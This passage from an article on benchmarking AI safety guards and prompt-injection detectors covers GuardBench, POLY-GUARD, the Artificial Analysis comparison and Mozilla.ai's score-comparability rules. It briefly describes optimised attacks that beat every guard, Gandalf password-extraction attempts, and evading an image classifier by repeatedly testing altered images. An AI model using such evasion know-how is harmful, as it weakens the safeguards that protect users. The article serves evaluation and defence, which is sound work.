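| Test set | Larger model: general → guard | Smaller model: general → guard |
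|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 80.4% → 82.9% | 78.7% → 82.9% |
| ToxicChat | 76.7% → 79.3% | 75.9% → 79.9% |

Fine-tuning added between 2.5 and 4.2 points in public testing, compared with 11.5 and 13.8 points on OpenAI's internal multi-policy test. The internal test may be better at measuring what the fine-tuning was meant to improve. The gains could also be larger there because the internal test resembled the training data. An outside multi-policy test could help tell these explanations apart. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

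### The same prompts in five languages

For the translated sets, Bassani and Sanchez used a Google model to translate about 31,000 English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers rated about 100 translations per language and gave them an average above four out of five. That is a reasonable check on whether the translations read well, but it covers about one prompt in 300, so it can't show how often translation changed which label was correct, for instance by turning a slur into an ordinary word.

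The translations revealed large differences between guards that did about equally well in English. MD-Judge's F1 fell from 0.861 in English to 0.683 in German, while Llama Guard Defensive's fell only from 0.850 to 0.819. But 61% of the prompts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score about 0.76 in any language. In German, only two models beat that figure: Llama Guard Defensive and its sibling, Llama Guard Permissive. (Bassani and Sanchez call the Defensive model's results encouraging, and it is a strict guard, so the false positive rate would be worth knowing.)

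In a later GuardBench ranking of 15 open guards, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the first eight places. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B led with an average F1 of 86.4%. In IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the IBM researcher Inkit Padhi welcomed how well the models did on "benchmarks we hadn't tested them on". However, Padhi and colleagues had used ToxicChat, which is part of GuardBench, in their own tests. IBM could also have trained the models on data from the other benchmarks' sources without testing on it.

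The ranking also favours guards that work in several languages more than the label "average" suggests. It gives equal weight to six scores: one for English responses, one for English prompts, and four for translations of those prompts. Five sixths of the result therefore depends on the same set of about 31,000 prompts. MD-Judge ranks 11th, but it ranks fifth, ahead of two of the Granite models, if we average only the two English scores. A company with English-speaking users would want the English-only ranking, although MD-Judge's training on BeaverTails may have raised its score on the responses.

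The newest guards in the ranking belong to the Granite 3.2 family. The ranking lacks Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard, and every guard from 2026, so it is probably no longer updated. Anyone can still run the library on a new guard, but developers of new guards have had years to train on its public datasets.

### Tests written from policies

A suite is less exposed to overfitting if people can generate new items for it. POLY-GUARD (Kang et al., 2025), also titled *GuardSet-X*, generates its items from written rules. Its more than 100,000 examples cover over 400 categories of risk. If developers train on the current items, others can generate new ones from the same rules. People who dispute a label can also look up the rule the item is supposed to break.

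In tests of 19 guards, F1 varied a lot between categories. Newer guards tended to cover more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on common ones, a weakness that an overall average could easily hide. Every guard remained vulnerable to attacks that a program had optimised against it.

Some of the variation between categories is probably noise. If the examples were spread evenly and half were unsafe, each category would have about 125 unsafe items and each rule about 50. For a guard with 80% recall, the 95% interval would be roughly 7 points either way for a category and 11 points for a single rule. A low score on one rule may therefore be due to chance.

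A guard trained on the first edition of a test may recognise the phrasing of new items in the second if the same language model wrote both editions, as ExpGuard may have done with its generated prompts. Using a different model for each edition would help. Having people write a small part of the test would also help, because a guard that did much worse on that part would probably have learned the generator's style.

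### One protocol for every guard

Artificial Analysis ran every guard on three public datasets in the same documented way. It averaged each guard's F1 scores across the datasets with equal weight, so that the largest dataset would not dominate.

| Dataset | Prompts | Share of all prompts | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 70% | 33% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 23% | 33% |
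| XSTest | 450 | 6% | 33% |

Each XSTest prompt therefore counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. Equal weights also don't give the datasets equal influence, because false positives affect F1 differently in each. Halving our example guard's false positive rate from 5% to 2.5% would raise its F1 from about 0.65 to 0.75 on ToxicChat, where 7% of prompts are unsafe, but only from about 0.86 to 0.87 on XSTest, where 44% are unsafe. A developer who wanted to climb this ranking would do best to reduce false positives on ToxicChat, which may not be what customers need.

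Artificial Analysis published every prompt it gave the guards in its comparison. Where a developer had documented an input format, Artificial Analysis used it unchanged. For each guard that expects a policy, it wrote one broad policy and kept it fixed across all three datasets. Keeping the policy fixed prevents an evaluator from overfitting by rewriting it after seeing the guard's mistakes. No prompt includes a dataset's name or labels.

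Publication also lets outsiders find differences in the guards' instructions that affect the scores. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard gives a request for a "steamy romance scene" between adults as an example of safe content, while the taxonomy given to one of NVIDIA's guards lists "Sexual" as an unsafe category. If a ToxicChat annotator marked a request for erotica as toxic, gpt-oss-safeguard would lose a point for following its instructions. The rule given to Granite Guardian covers jailbreak attempts, but the gpt-oss-safeguard policy doesn't mention them.

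The gpt-oss-safeguard policy has a smaller inconsistency. It labels its examples 1 and 0 but requires a short record containing the word "safe" or "unsafe". A guard that answered "1" would have made the right decision in the wrong format. Nobody outside Artificial Analysis could have noticed any of this from a chart of F1 scores.

A fixed protocol does not prevent a guard from being tested on data that appeared in its training set or closely resembles it. All three datasets are public, and WildGuard's developers also created WildGuardTest, so their guard has an advantage on a third of the score. A simple remedy would be to also publish WildGuard's average on the other two datasets, and to do the same for any other guard trained on WildGuard's data.

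Artificial Analysis produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA and ranks several NVIDIA guards in it, but says it carried out the analysis independently. Publishing the prompts makes it hard to favour a guard while running the test. It protects less against a choice of datasets that happens to suit one company's guards, and only a wider range of datasets would settle that concern. Artificial Analysis describes the work as exploratory and not a full benchmark, and says later tests should include long conversations, tool use, images and policies supplied at run time.

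### Rules for comparing scores

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software collects scores from different sources and identifies which ones can be compared. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and harness (the code that runs the test and computes the score). The software groups results by these details and never shows scores from different groups side by side, so an F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 can't appear next to one at the best possible threshold. It shows a missing score as a dash so that readers don't mistake it for zero.

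Each score can also carry a flag for contamination. Of the 78 scores listed on the pages for 12 guards, five have the flag. The rest are blank, including all 10 of *DuoGuard*'s. A blank could mean that someone checked and found nothing, that nobody checked, or that the training data is closed. Readers should draw very different conclusions in each case.

The flags are informative where they appear. The next table shows six models' results on prompt-injection tests, taken from pages such as *Deepset*, *Jasper*, *PIGuard* and *Prompt Guard 2*. NotInject contains harmless prompts with words common in attacks, and Gandalf contains attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Asterisks mark flagged scores.

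| Detector | F1 on deepset's data | Harmless NotInject prompts flagged | Gandalf attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 0.992* | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Jasper | 0.983* | 84.2% | 92.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.800 | 8.4%* | 95.5% |
| DuoGuard | 0.475 | 1.1% | 47.3% |
| HarmAug-Guard | 0.390 | 1.8% | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.235 | 3.2% | 97.3% |

Deepset scores highest on its own developer's data, where it is nearly perfect, but it flags most of the harmless prompts in NotInject, so the first column alone would mislead a reader choosing a model. PIGuard looks best overall, but its NotInject score also comes from its own developer's data. Prompt Guard 2 comes last on deepset's data but catches the most Gandalf attacks. Meta built this version for explicit attacks, which may explain its low score on deepset's data.

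The contamination flag isn't used to decide whether two scores are comparable, so a contaminated score stays in the same group as clean ones, with only a warning beside it. Software that ranked each group automatically would put Deepset first. Ranking flagged scores separately, or leaving them out of rankings, would be safer.

The rule about dataset revisions has a similar gap, because all 78 entries list the revision as "unspecified". Mozilla.ai's documentation gives scores from two versions of ToxicChat as an example of scores that nobody should compare, but if both entries were marked "unspecified", the check would treat the versions as the same. The risk is low for scores that Mozilla.ai measured together, and higher for figures that someone adds later from a paper.

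This matters most for WildGuard, whose developers trained it on the WildGuardMix dataset. The guard's any-guardrail page lists a flagged F1 score of 0.956 on "wildguardmix". WildGuardMix has a training part and a test part, and the entry doesn't show which one the items came from. The score could therefore reflect memorised answers or only familiarity with the source.

Threshold rules are also harder to match than they appear. Nearly all the entries use "native-valid", which counts each guard's own decision to accept or reject, but the guards differ in strictness under this rule. Qwen3Guard's default setting treats "controversial" as a rejection. For most guards that write out their verdict, the software also counts unreadable outputs as flags, but for Llama Guard it accepts any output that doesn't contain the word "unsafe".

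The next table covers the eight content-safety guards among the 12, including *PolyGuard*, *HarmAug-Guard* and *Nemotron Content Safety*. The last two columns give false positive rates on safe prompts that sound dangerous, taken from XSTest and a later dataset, OR-Bench.

| Guard | F1 on WildGuardMix | XSTest prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.969 | 12.8% | 81.4% |
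| PolyGuard | 0.966 | 1.6% | 73.3% |
| HarmAug-Guard | 0.958 | 3.6% | 28.8% |
| WildGuard | 0.956* | 1.2% | 78.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.916 | 10.0% | 43.9% |
| Nemotron | 0.888 | 26.0% | 67.4% |
| DuoGuard | 0.875 | 2.8% | 24.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.830 | 2.8% | 12.6% |

WildGuard flagged 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 78.9% of those in OR-Bench, although both datasets are meant to test whether guards overreact to safe prompts. An evaluator who used only XSTest would have concluded that WildGuard almost never overreacts. Guards may have learned XSTest's style because developers have used it for so long. Alternatively, OR-Bench's prompts may be closer to real harm, and some product developers would want to block them. Reading a sample of the flagged prompts would help to decide between these explanations.

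Llama Guard 3, a successor to Inan and colleagues' guard, scores lowest on WildGuardMix and raises the fewest false alarms on OR-Bench. The three guards that flag the most OR-Bench prompts are all among the top four on WildGuardMix. The highest WildGuardMix scores may therefore partly reflect strictness rather than skill.

Readers also have to infer the sample size. All eight OR-Bench rates are exact multiples of 1/285, so the harness probably used 285 prompts. That is enough to separate WildGuard from Llama Guard 3, but WildGuard and Qwen's guard differ by only seven prompts. The Qwen3Guard page covers three model sizes but lists one set of scores, without saying which size they belong to. The default is the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, so the scores may not describe the 8-billion-parameter guard that Young tested.

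### Tests kept private

Developers can still train on the test items despite these safeguards. Keeping the items private prevents this, at least until they leak. Lakera, a security company, withholds the items in PINT, its test of prompt-injection detectors, but it also sells one of the detectors that PINT ranks. AILuminate uses hidden prompts for its official grades.

Open weights make private testing easier. The evaluator can download the guard and run it offline, so the developer never receives the test items. To test a hosted guard, the evaluator has to send every item to the developer's servers, where the company could keep copies, which would make each round of testing a little less private than the last.

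A developer can also overfit to a private test without seeing it, by submitting many versions and keeping the best one. Suppose the test has 500 items and a developer submits 20 versions of a guard that are all truly 85% accurate. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 1.6 points.

If the errors of the 20 versions were independent, the best version would score on average about 1.9 standard errors, or 3 points, above the true figure. Versions of one guard make many of the same mistakes, so the actual excess would be smaller. An organiser can limit this excess by allowing few submissions or by publishing the score of the first one.

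The main drawback of keeping a test private is that outsiders cannot check its labels. Public data or counts revealed many of the problems described so far, such as the duplicate BeaverTails pairs with opposite labels and the ten safe prompts among Young's 145 new ones. A private test could contain equally serious mistakes, and every guard's developer would have to accept the result. This is more worrying when the organiser sells a competing product, because it alone decides what counts as correct.

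An organiser could keep most of a test secret and still allow some checking. It could publish a random tenth of the items and replace them in the next edition, which would let outsiders estimate the error rate in the labels. It could also publish a hash of the test before anyone runs it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes it. When the organiser retires the test and releases the items, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody altered the labels after seeing the results. Bassani and Sanchez chose a looser compromise, sharing the datasets they created under a research-only licence with people who give a good reason.

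### Material nobody can share

Some test data can't legally be shared. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so researchers can't collect or publish a test set of them. A developer can report how well an image classifier detects such material, but other researchers usually can't repeat the test.

An independent group can still check part of the claim. Many images that such a classifier might wrongly flag are legal, such as medical illustrations or pictures of adults. If the people pictured have agreed, the group can assemble a test set of these images and measure the false positive rate. Measuring recall is difficult because it requires the illegal images themselves.

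One indirect approach is to use one detector for whether an image shows a child and another for whether it is sexual, and to test each on legal images. If each detector catches 90% of the relevant images, both will flag between 80% and 90% of the images that have both features, depending on how much their misses overlap. But this assumes that the detectors work as well on illegal images as on legal ones, which outside evaluators cannot test.

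A better solution is for organisations that already hold the data to run the tests. Some police forces and child-protection organisations may lawfully hold this material, and they could run an openly licensed classifier on it and publish only the totals. To make the results comparable, every classifier would need the same images, definitions and threshold rule, and the custodian would need enough technical staff to run them properly. However, developers have a reason to hesitate before releasing the weights, because anyone who downloads them can privately test altered images until one evades detection. A developer could avoid that by giving the weights only to the custodian, which would allow an independent test without an open release.
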